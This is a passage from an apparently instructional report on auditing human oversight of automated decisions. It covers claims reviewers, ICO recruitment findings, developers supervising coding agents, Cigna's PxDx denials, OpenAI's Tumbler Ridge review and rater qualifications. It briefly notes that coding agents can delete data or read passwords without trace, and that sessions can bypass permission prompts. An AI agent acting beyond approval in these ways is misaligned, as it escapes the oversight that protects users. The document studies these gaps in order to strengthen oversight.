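(20 reviewers × 120 hours × 60 minutes) ÷ (24,000 claims × 10 minutes) = 60%

The reviewers have time to review 14,400 claims properly, but not the other 9,600. To cover them all, the insurer would need 34 reviewers, five more than the earlier estimate, which counted the whole working day as review time.

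Managers are likely to dispute the ten minutes, so the timing exercise with senior examiners needs careful design. The examiners should review a random sample of recent claims, say 60, with no quota to meet. They use the same screens as the reviewers, read whatever they need and write down their reasons. The auditor times each claim from opening to recorded decision, including any wait for documents to load, and compares the decisions with reference answers set by other examiners. If the timed examiners made many mistakes, even their pace was too fast.

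The calculation should use the mean time, because a few long claims can take up much of the day. If three quarters of claims take about seven minutes and the rest about 19, the mean is ten minutes but the median is about seven. Planning with the median would understate the work by 1,200 hours a month.

The mean is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 60. With a standard deviation of six minutes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.5 to 11.5 minutes. Even at 8.5 minutes, the team could properly review only 71% of the claims, so the finding does not depend on the exact mean.

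The calculation does not show how reviewers cope with the shortage. They might spend six minutes on every claim, or ten on some and almost none on the rest. Recorded decision times can help show which they do. The insurer could also decide openly that some low-risk claims need only a brief check. Similarly, He and colleagues recommend that software companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer examine.

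### Hiring managers who never reach the low scores

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) describes how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. According to the *Introduction* to the findings, the ICO contacted 37 employers in 2025 and gathered information by video meeting or email. Employers supplied privacy notices and risk assessments, and some demonstrated their tools from both the candidate's and the employer's side.

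Most of the employers thought their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

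An auditor who followed only a successful application through this process would have seen a genuine review. The walkthroughs have to include rejected candidates, because the ICO's *Key findings* report that employers had most difficulty combining speed with meaningful human involvement when rejecting applicants. In one of its examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 833 hours.

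The ICO found employers using yes/no "kill questions", such as whether a candidate has the right to work in the UK, to reject people before they are scored. The ICO does not regard the result as a decision, because the software only applies a fixed rule. The filter still belongs on the auditor's map, because an error in it would reject people whose applications no reviewer sees.

The ICO describes this work as voluntary engagement rather than an audit. It chose employers it suspected of using such tools, so 16 of 37 is not an estimate for employers in general. It also examined processes rather than outcomes, and does not report how many candidates employers wrongly rejected.

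### Developers who check the plan or the tests

At AI and software companies, much of the review consists of developers supervising coding agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents for work at least weekly, speaking with each for about an hour in July or August 2025. They asked the developers what oversight meant to them and what they did before, during and after an agent's run, then sorted the answers into themes.

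Developers began overseeing the agent before it started the task. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and planned the task with it, often splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked for its reasoning. They mainly checked the result afterwards.

Even then, the developers did not always check the code itself. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, or skimmed summaries and function names. When the subject was unfamiliar, some trusted the agent because they had no basis for disagreeing. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Practice also varied with the stakes. Another developer read and approved every line of serious work,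 while several let agents run freely on prototypes.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were fairly experienced users. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it less risky to skip live monitoring. The study therefore cannot show how people supervise an agent that runs for hours. It does give auditors a reason to ask, for any approved change, whether the developer read the code, the plan or the test results.

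The auditor must also ask about the agent's actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, so careful code review is poor evidence that someone also checks the actions.

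Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle an agent's requests for permission. About 48% believed they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so careless approval may be more common than these answers suggest.

### Where reconstruction fails

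Sometimes the necessary records do not exist. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. In a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Royce Priem pointed out that nobody can establish later what a reviewer saw, or whether intervention was still possible, unless a system recorded it at the time. The auditor can ask the organisation to start recording this information and examine the next few weeks of records, but can only conclude that the evidence for the earlier period is missing.

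People may also work more carefully when an auditor is watching. Interviews do not solve this, because people can also describe their own work inaccurately. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers' actual reviewing differed from their stated intentions. Logs from the weeks before the audit was announced are a better check. If the insurer's reviewers open the claim file in 95% of observed cases but opened it in only 40% of cases during the previous month, the lower figure is the better guide to normal work. The observation still shows that reviewers know how to use the file.

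The workflow can also change during the audit. For example, Anthropic began switching the Claude Code default from user approval to auto mode on 14 August 2026, starting with new sessions. Users who had set their own default kept it, and enterprise customers initially had to opt in. A small company audited from July to September could therefore have had both arrangements at once. Even before the change, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed the permission prompts.

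In that case, the auditor should split the period at the date of the change, count the sessions under each arrangement separately and repeat the walkthrough for the new one. An ICO audit visit typically lasts three to five days, and the ICO warns that such a short inspection cannot be conclusive. At the insurer, the auditor could request the list of changes one last time just before writing the report, to check whether the twenty reviewers still follow the mapped workflow.

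## Building the history of incidents and near misses

The workflow map shows only where a review could fail, so the auditor also compiles an incident file, a single list of every known failure in the audit period. The evidence is rarely in one place, because complaints go to one department, refunds to another and lawsuits to a third.

### What counts as an incident

Four kinds of event belong in the file:

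- **Wrong output accepted:** 480 cases a month at the invented insurer.
- **Correct output overridden:** 461 cases a month.
- **Review skipped:** an output takes effect without a human decision, as with the 800 claims that turned up when the auditor compared the logs. This is an incident even if all 800 outputs were correct, because nobody had checked.
- **Escalation ignored:** a reviewer passes on a doubtful case, and nobody with authority answers before the decision takes effect. If a supervisor considers the objection and rejects it, that is a decision, and the file should include the reasons.

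The auditor should write these definitions down before collecting anything. Otherwise a manager can reclassify an awkward case as a customer-service matter. The auditor should also count incidents and affected cases separately in the file, because a single wrong setting may have released all 800 unreviewed claims, which would be one incident with 800 affected cases.

Near misses belong in the file too. The reviewers' 480 correct overrides a month are near misses that the review caught as intended, and the override log already covers them. Near misses caught by luck are easier to lose. Suppose the post office returns a wrongful refusal letter because the address is out of date, and the clerk who looks up the new address notices that the refusal was wrong. The review failed just as it would have if the letter had arrived, but a file limited to actual harm would omit the case. Near misses are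 also more common than serious harm, so patterns show up in them sooner.

### Where to look, and what each source misses

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Wrongful refusals that claimants noticed | People who assume the refusal was right; people who received money in error |
| Appeals and reversals | Refusals that a second decision-maker found wrong | People who never appeal; errors that the appeal repeats |
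| Refunds and corrected payments | Errors that someone fixed, with the amounts | The cause; errors that nobody fixed |
| Legal claims | Serious harm, with documents | Small losses; recent errors |
| Override notes | Errors that reviewers caught | Every wrong output that reviewers accepted |
| Support tickets | Files that would not open; overrides that would not save | Errors of judgement; faults that staff have learned to work around |
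| Staff reports | Skipped reviews, ignored escalations, near misses | Anything for which staff expect blame |
| Public incident databases | Kinds of failure at similar organisations | Failures that nobody made public; how often each kind occurs |

Most of these sources are more likely to capture wrongly refused claims than wrongly paid ones. Claimants have a reason to complain when the insurer refuses a valid claim, but not when it pays an invalid one. An auditor who relied on complaints would therefore conclude that almost all of the reviewers' errors are wrongful refusals.

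Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers facing lawsuits have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' insurance claims, and that proving otherwise can be hard. An organisation that records which system produced each output can quickly check whether an algorithm was involved.

Auditors can use public databases for ideas about what to look for, but not to count incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Cigna* page has a single incident, number 591, for the American health insurer's alleged rejection of more than 300,000 claims. The incident is dated 24 July 2023, the day patients sued, although the denials took place the year before.

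### What a usable record contains

The table completes the record for the water-damage claim from the insurer walkthrough, on the assumption that the refusal turned out to be wrong.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type and extent | Wrong output accepted; one claim |
| AI output | Refuse, "gradual leak"; model version and settings on that date |
| What the reviewer saw | The recommendation and the AI's summary; the reviewer did not open the file |
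| Length of review | Three minutes, from 11:40 to 11:43 |
| Decision and reason | Refusal confirmed; no reason entered |
| Escalation | None |
| Reference answer | Pay; two senior examiners relied on a plumber's report of a burst pipe |
| Harm | The claimant borrowed $6,200 for repairs |
| Discovery | Complaint, 19 days after the letter |
| Correction | Paid in full; search for similar claims under way |
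| Causes | Open until the root-cause analysis is complete |

Almost any incident looks like carelessness if the record omits what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. The recorded time is an upper limit on how long the reviewer paid attention, since a reviewer may leave a claim open while answering the phone. If the software lets reviewers approve many claims at once, the auditor has to divide the time for the batch by the number of claims in it.

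### Cigna's batch denials

That division produced the best-known figure in the history of automated claims review, an average of 1.2 seconds per denial. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a medical director (a doctor employed by the insurer) signed the denial. Former employees said that these doctors saw no patient records and signed in batches. The 1.2-second average comes from internal documents, which showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022.

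All 300,000 decisions therefore took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which at the average pace is about 40 hours' work. Cigna could have learned this without journalists, because it sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

Managers also had reason to know that appeals would reveal little. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 of 300,000 denials.

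Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said it is used for relatively low-cost procedures and only after treatment. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that Cigna automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx, and that the PxDx claims it declines are less than 1% of its total volume. Both sides' numbers can be right, since 1% of a very large number of claims is still a large number. Whether the software counts as AI also matters little to an auditor of human review, because a doctor was supposed to check its output before Cigna sent the denial.

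The evidence does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The doctors signed off too quickly to have been checking them, but a code mismatch may often be a good reason not to pay.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the patients' lawsuit to continue. According to Courthouse News, claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty survived because Cigna's terms require a doctor to evaluate the need for care. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people.

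### Tracing one denial to its causes

Root-cause analysis is a step-by-step search for the underlying causes of a failure. The investigator keeps asking why until the answer is something the organisation can change. ProPublica's report describes one PxDx denial in enough detail to show the method.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had persistent bone pain. In the autumn of 2021 his doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary".

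1. **Why did Cigna refuse?** PxDx had marked the claim as a mismatch between test and diagnosis.
2. **Why did the medical director not stop the refusal?** By the former employees' account, directors signed PxDx denials without seeing the patient's records.
3. **Why did they work without the records?** An ordinary medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the test. PxDx made it cheap to refuse such claims, and reading files would have removed the saving.
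4. **Why did the first appeal not correct the error?** A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. A patient's first test is how a doctor would find one.
5. **Why did managers not notice the pattern?** The scorecards measured how many cases directors cleared, and few patients were likely to appeal.

Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

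For each cause, the investigator then asks whether removing it would have prevented the error. Giving the first doctor the file might not have been enough, because the second doctor cited the records and still refused. The standard for approving the test was also at fault, so if the company had only added a link to the file, other patients would still have been refused. Cigna disputes ProPublica's description of the process, and an auditor inside the company would have to confirm each answer from logs and interviews.

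### The moral crumple zone

The denial letter carried the medical director's signature, but not those of the people who had compiled the list and designed the scorecards. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the director's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, which the EDPS quotes, the human operator nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

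An incident file can encourage investigators to blame the reviewer if its form asks for the reviewer's name but not for what was on the screen. An auditor can check for this in the column of corrections. If 45 of 50 entries are reminders or extra training for the reviewer, the investigators probably stopped looking for causes too early.

Reviewers can still be at fault. To check whether the reviewer or the review setup caused a mistake, the auditor can give the same claim to ten other competent reviewers with the same screen and time limit. If seven of them make the same mistake, disciplining the first reviewer will not prevent the next mistake. If all ten get it right, the insurer has a reason to look at the first reviewer's work, starting with the workload on the day.

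### OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. The company banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for referral. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated the case. Some urged leaders to alert Canadian police,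 but the leaders decided against it.

On those facts an auditor would not record an ignored escalation, because OpenAI's leaders considered the warning and rejected it. Whether they were wrong depends on the standard applied. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence might not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI would refer the account today. The auditor should therefore score the decision under both the rule in force in June 2025 and the present one, and attribute the problem to the old rule if the decision followed it.

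The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits instead say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a further allegation that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision and denied that public relations played any role.

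A dated record of who decided, on what information and why would settle much of this dispute. OpenAI is challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the failure to alert police in an April letter reported by Fortune (2026). In November the company asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all the lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as speech. On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). A hearing on OpenAI's request to move the litigation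 to British Columbia is due on 17 December, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

The released logs will let outsiders read what the user wrote, but to judge the review, an auditor would also need to know which of those messages the reviewers saw in June 2025. Anyone who knows about the shooting will read the messages as a warning, so a fairer test would mix the account with others that OpenAI flagged that month and give them all to examiners who do not know what happened afterwards. The auditor would also count unnecessary referrals, because OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that a needless police visit can cause.

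*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister asked OpenAI to reassess, for possible referral to the police, every message it had flagged in the past year. This look-back, a second examination of past cases, could turn up other accounts that OpenAI should have referred, but not conversations that the automated system never flagged. OpenAI discovered Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account only after the shooter's name became public.

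### Why an empty file proves little

An organisation with no recorded incidents may have a good review process or poor reporting of failures. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many failures of AI systems look so much like ordinary work that staff come to accept them as normal, and that such failures also make people less able to notice later ones. It is a perspective article and does not estimate how common this is.

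If half of the insurer's 480 wrong acceptances each month are wrongful refusals, there are 240 wrongful refusals a month. Ali Rogin reported on PBS News Hour that US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, the insurer would receive about one appeal against a wrongful refusal every two months. Even at the 5% that Cigna expected, it would receive only 12 a month. People with valid claims may appeal more often than others, but their rate would have to be many times higher before the appeals file fairly reflected the number of wrongful refusals.

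The auditor can test the incident file by taking 20 errors known from another source, such as corrected payments, and checking whether each has a record. If only three do, the file is not a reliable record of other errors. A sudden rise in staff reports after managers promise not to punish honest mistakes is usually a good sign, because staff are probably reporting more of the errors they find rather than reviewing less carefully.

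### Estimating the incidents nobody found

An auditor can combine two incomplete sources to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose the insurer's auditor wants to know how many valid claims above $5,000 were wrongly denied in a year. Complaints reveal 60. The auditor then orders a look-back, a blind re-review of a random quarter of the year's denials above $5,000 by examiners who know nothing of the complaints. They find 40 wrongful denials, 12 of them already among the complaints. The insurer now knows of 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 separate cases.

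The look-back found 12 of the 60 complaint cases, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all serious wrongful denials, then its 40 cases are a fifth of the total:

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

About 112 cases would still be unknown. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals they catch again.

A simpler calculation would multiply the 40 cases by four, because the look-back covered a random quarter of the denials. That gives only 160 because it leaves out errors that the examiners saw but didn't recognise. About 15 of the 60 complaint cases should have fallen into that quarter, but the examiners identified only 12, or 80% of the expected number. Dividing 160 by 0.8 gives 200 again.

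The estimate assumes that a wrongful denial that led to a complaint is as likely as any other to turn up in the look-back. When both sources tend to find the same cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. This could easily happen at the insurer, because claimants who send in complete documents may be readier to complain, and examiners can spot an error more easily in a complete file. The next table splits the same 60, 40 and 12 cases by how complete the file was.

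| | Complete file | Incomplete file | All cases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found through complaints | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found in the look-back | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Found in both | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 150 | 200 |

Separate estimates for the two groups add up to 250, compared with 200 from the single calculation. Splitting the cases corrects only for differences the auditor can observe. Some errors are so obscure that neither claimants nor examiners notice them, so 200 is better read as a likely minimum than a midpoint.

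Other mistakes push the estimate up. If a manager removes claims with open complaints from the look-back, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total is too large. The same happens if the auditor does not notice that a complaint and a look-back finding concern the same claim, so matching them by claim number is safer than matching by name.

The estimate is also subject to chance because it rests on only 12 matches. With 16 matches it would have been 150, and with 8 it would have been 300. A common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120 to 265, which does not account for dependence between the sources. The audit report should give the 88 confirmed cases and the estimated total as separate figures, since the insurer can reopen the 88 at once but must search for the others.

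## Checking who the reviewers are and what they are trained to do

Some of the errors in an incident file got through because the reviewer did not know enough to recognise them. To find out how common this is, the auditor checks three kinds of qualification separately:

- **Subject knowledge:** medicine, credit, law, insurance terms or the language of a conversation.
- **System knowledge:** how this particular AI system works and which errors it tends to make.
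- **Reviewing skill:** the ability to look for evidence against a recommendation, give a specific reason for a decision and pass on a doubtful case.

A person can have one of these without the others. Police and judges in the Basque Country use EPV-R, a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS describes reports that the police and judges often lacked the training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed its recommendations uncritically. More legal education would not have fixed that. An engineer who built the invented insurer's model may know how it fails and still be unable to judge a plumber's report.

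### The competency matrix

The insurer's competency matrix should cover all three kinds, with a separate version for each role, because a supervisor who settles disputed claims needs different knowledge from a reviewer of home claims. The table shows three rows for one invented reviewer of home claims.

| Requirement | Evidence on file | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge: applies the water-damage terms correctly | Adjuster's licence; five years in claims | The licence is valid, but the reviewer has decided no claim without the AI's recommendation for 14 months | Unproven until an unaided test |
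| System knowledge: recognises the current model's known errors | Certificate from a course in February | The insurer installed a new model in June | Not met |
| Reviewing skill: checks the file and gives a specific reason | Supervisor's approval after 50 supervised reviews | In 18 of 20 recent decisions, the reason is specific and matches the file | Met |

The auditor checks the licence in the issuing body's register, which may show an expiry or restriction that the insurer's copy does not. Training records should include the course materials and test answers, because a certificate may prove only that someone clicked through the slides. The auditor also asks for each test's pass mark and the number of attempts. Evidence of recent unaided practice has to come from the decision logs.

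The auditor then compares the matrix with the review log to see who decided which claims. Suppose six of the twenty reviewers have had no training on the June model, and each reviewer decides 1,200 claims a month. The training department could report that 70% of reviewers are up to date while the other six decide 7,200 claims a month without knowing the new model's typical errors.

Even a valid licence shows only what a reviewer once knew, not whether they catch this system's errors. Only experiments can establish whether experience protects people against wrong AI advice. Expertise may also make reviewers too ready to override. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises a JAMA essay which argues that highly trained experts distrust accurate algorithmic advice the most. Two of the essay's four authors have an interest in that argument,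 since one runs a health AI company and the other has invested in OpenAI. Still, an auditor who recommends hiring more senior reviewers should check that the false override rate does not rise.

### What training should contain

The EDPS says reviewer training should cover at least how the system works, its limits, what actions the job involves, and which tools let the reviewer correct the system or take back control. Reviewers should also know the purpose of the review, including whether false alarms or missed cases do more harm. A false alarm about payment fraud inconveniences a bank customer, while a missed case of breast cancer can be fatal. Where there is no objectively right answer, as with toxic language, reviewers need criteria for a good decision.

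The EDPS also wants reviewers to see a sample of the system's failures and learn how to respond to at least the most common ones. It cites research showing that seeing failures firsthand during training can reduce automation bias. The insurer can use cases from its incident file, such as the burst pipe that the AI classified as a gradual leak. Reviewers can learn from that case to check the plumber's report, which a general lecture on AI mistakes would not teach them.

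The insurer should keep some of these failures out of the course and use them in the test. If trainers teach 20 cases and then test reviewers on the same 20, a high score may only show that they remember the answers. Ten unfamiliar cases of the same types would show whether reviewers can recognise those types of failure in new cases.

A model update can make reviewers' training obsolete, which is why the EDPS checklist calls for reassessing oversight after each one. Suppose the insurer's old model often misread scanned invoices, and reviewers learned to check every scan. The new model reads scans well but misclassifies burst-pipe claims. Reviewers who took the February course will keep checking scans and may miss the new errors.

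To measure the problem, the auditor counts the claims each reviewer decided between a model release and that reviewer's next training. This only works if the insurer knows when the model changed. If an outside vendor supplies the model, the contract should require notice of each update and a description of how the model's errors have changed.

### Measurable requirements in breast screening

Breast screening rules show how "suitably experienced" can be defined in numbers. In the United States, the federal rules in eCFR's *Quality standards* apply to every doctor who interprets mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Besides a medical licence, a new reader normally needs at least 60 hours of documented education in mammography, and either specialist certification or three months of formal training. The table lists further rules that an insurer could adapt, with suggested equivalents.

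| US rule for mammogram readers | Possible equivalent for claims reviewers |
|---|---|
| 240 examinations read under direct supervision in the six months before qualifying | A set number of supervised reviews before working alone |
| 960 examinations read in every 24 months | A minimum number of claims decided without the AI |
| 15 education credits in every 36 months | Regular courses on policy terms and recent errors |
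| 8 hours of training before reading a new type of mammogram alone | Training before a new model goes live |
| Up to 240 supervised readings after falling below the minimum volume | Supervised reviews after a long absence |
| Training and experience records open to inspectors, and kept for at least 24 months after someone leaves | The same, including for contractors |

England's requirement is much higher. Under the National Health Service's guidance *Breast screening*, each reader should read at least 5,000 cases a year, of which 4,000 must be screening cases and 1,500 must be first readings. Local services check the numbers at least quarterly. The American minimum works out at 480 a year, less than a tenth as many. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) gives 480 and 5,000 as the two ends of the range of minimum standards. Because these standards differ so widely, an auditor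 should base any minimum on how the organisation's own reviewers perform in tests rather than borrow a number from medicine.

The rule on first readings is the most relevant to AI review. Two people read every mammogram in the English programme, and the second may know what the first decided. The first reader has no earlier opinion to follow. A reviewer at the insurer handles 14,400 claims a year, nearly three times the English minimum for mammograms, but sees the AI's recommendation on every one, so none of them would count as a first reading.

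*Guidance for breast screening mammographers* says that mammogram readers in England must also take part in PERFORMS, a scheme of test cases. The scheme makes its cases deliberately difficult and discourages trainees from taking them. A reader who misses 20% of the cancers in a test set does not necessarily miss 20% in ordinary work. Under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, readers' results in such schemes are therefore compared each year with their real-life figures.

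The English programme also plots each reader's cancer detection rate against their recall rate, the share of women they call back for more tests. The chart shows whether a reader could be finding more cancers simply by calling back more women. The insurer could plot each reviewer's catch rate against their false override rate for the same reason.

### Content moderators' qualifications and languages

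The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires disclosure. Under Article 42, very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must publish transparency reports at least every six months. The reports must state how many people work on content moderation for each official EU language and describe their qualifications, language expertise, training and support. They must also give indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation for each language.

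The article sets no minimum, so a platform can comply by accurately reporting that it has few qualified moderators in a language. The breakdown is still a useful model for an AI company whose staff read flagged conversations. If 6% of flagged conversations are in Polish and no reviewer reads Polish, the auditor should ask who decides those cases and whether that person relies on machine translation. A translation error could hide a threat from an otherwise well-qualified reviewer.

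### Who rates model answers

AI companies often hire the people who rate their models' answers through contractors. Google, for example, has used GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. According to The Tech Portal's *More than 200 contract workers cut from Google’s AI development teams* (2025), the workers who lost their jobs that August included many "super raters", specialists with advanced degrees who evaluated and rewrote answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Generalist raters without such degrees earned less but sometimes also received complex tasks.

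Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, are responsible for the workers' employment and working conditions. Whoever employs the raters, Google still needs to know whether they can judge its model's answers. An auditor would ask for the competency matrix from before and after the job cuts and check whether specialists were handling a smaller share of the specialist tasks.

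Other companies recruit experts through online platforms. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that one of the largest, Mercor, has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists in its network, a figure its chief executive gave Fast Company. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes how Mercor screened Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. An AI interviewer asked about a case she had handled, then asked detailed questions about the parents. Kozak now writes social-work tasks for an AI model, and a separate team reviews the model's answers.

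Questions about a real case are a reasonable test of subject knowledge, but Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that these automated interviews also analyse filler words, speaking speed and pacing to judge how logically a candidate thinks. Fluent speech is weak evidence that someone can find an error in a medical answer. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, but that rate doesn't show whether the people it accepts are good raters. To test the screening, an auditor could compare raters' interview scores with how often their later ratings match reference answers set by independent experts. If the two are unrelated, the interview is not selecting better raters.

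Screening also doesn't test raters' knowledge of the system or their reviewing skill, which they have to learn on the job. One contractor told Bianet that onboarding lacked human guidance, that scoring rules kept changing and that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. This is a single anonymous account, but an auditor can check each point from dated versions of the instructions and the task timer. The auditor also needs to separately analyze ratings made under different scoring rules.

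### Rating answers outside one's expertise

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the instructions for GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives both versions. The old guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new ones told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the expertise. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

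TechCrunch had seen the internal guidance, and Google's reply to Engadget did not dispute the wording. Google said raters also assess style and format. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, but together help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

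Google has a point about format, since raters can spot a broken table without medical training. Whether the arrangement also works for accuracy depends on how the raters' notes are used. If a rater writes "not my field" and the software drops the note but keeps a high overall score, the opinion of someone unqualified to judge the answer counts as evidence that it was correct. Averaging many ratings reduces random mistakes, but not the error that arises when most non-experts prefer the same fluent, wrong answer.

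The guidelines are internal, and Google did not say in 2024 how long the rule would last. The Tech Portal's report that complex tasks were going to generalists suggests that mismatches continued into 2025, though it does not mention the rule on skipping. An auditor would need the current instructions and a month of ratings with the accompanying notes. Specialists could then rate a sample of the same answers without seeing the first scores, which would show how often non-experts had approved a factual error.

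### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also lose subject knowledge through lack of practice. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that overseeing an AI system requires competence that people maintain by doing the work the system now does for them. It gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, no longer notices what a draft has left out.

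The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results.

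| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later examinations instead of 145. A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

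The study cannot show that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not assign doctors or centres to AI at random, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. Data from similar centres that had not yet introduced AI would have helped rule these out. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also urges caution. The review's search found no other study with direct evidence on the question, so the result is a reason to test reviewers but does not estimate how much skill a claims reviewer would lose.

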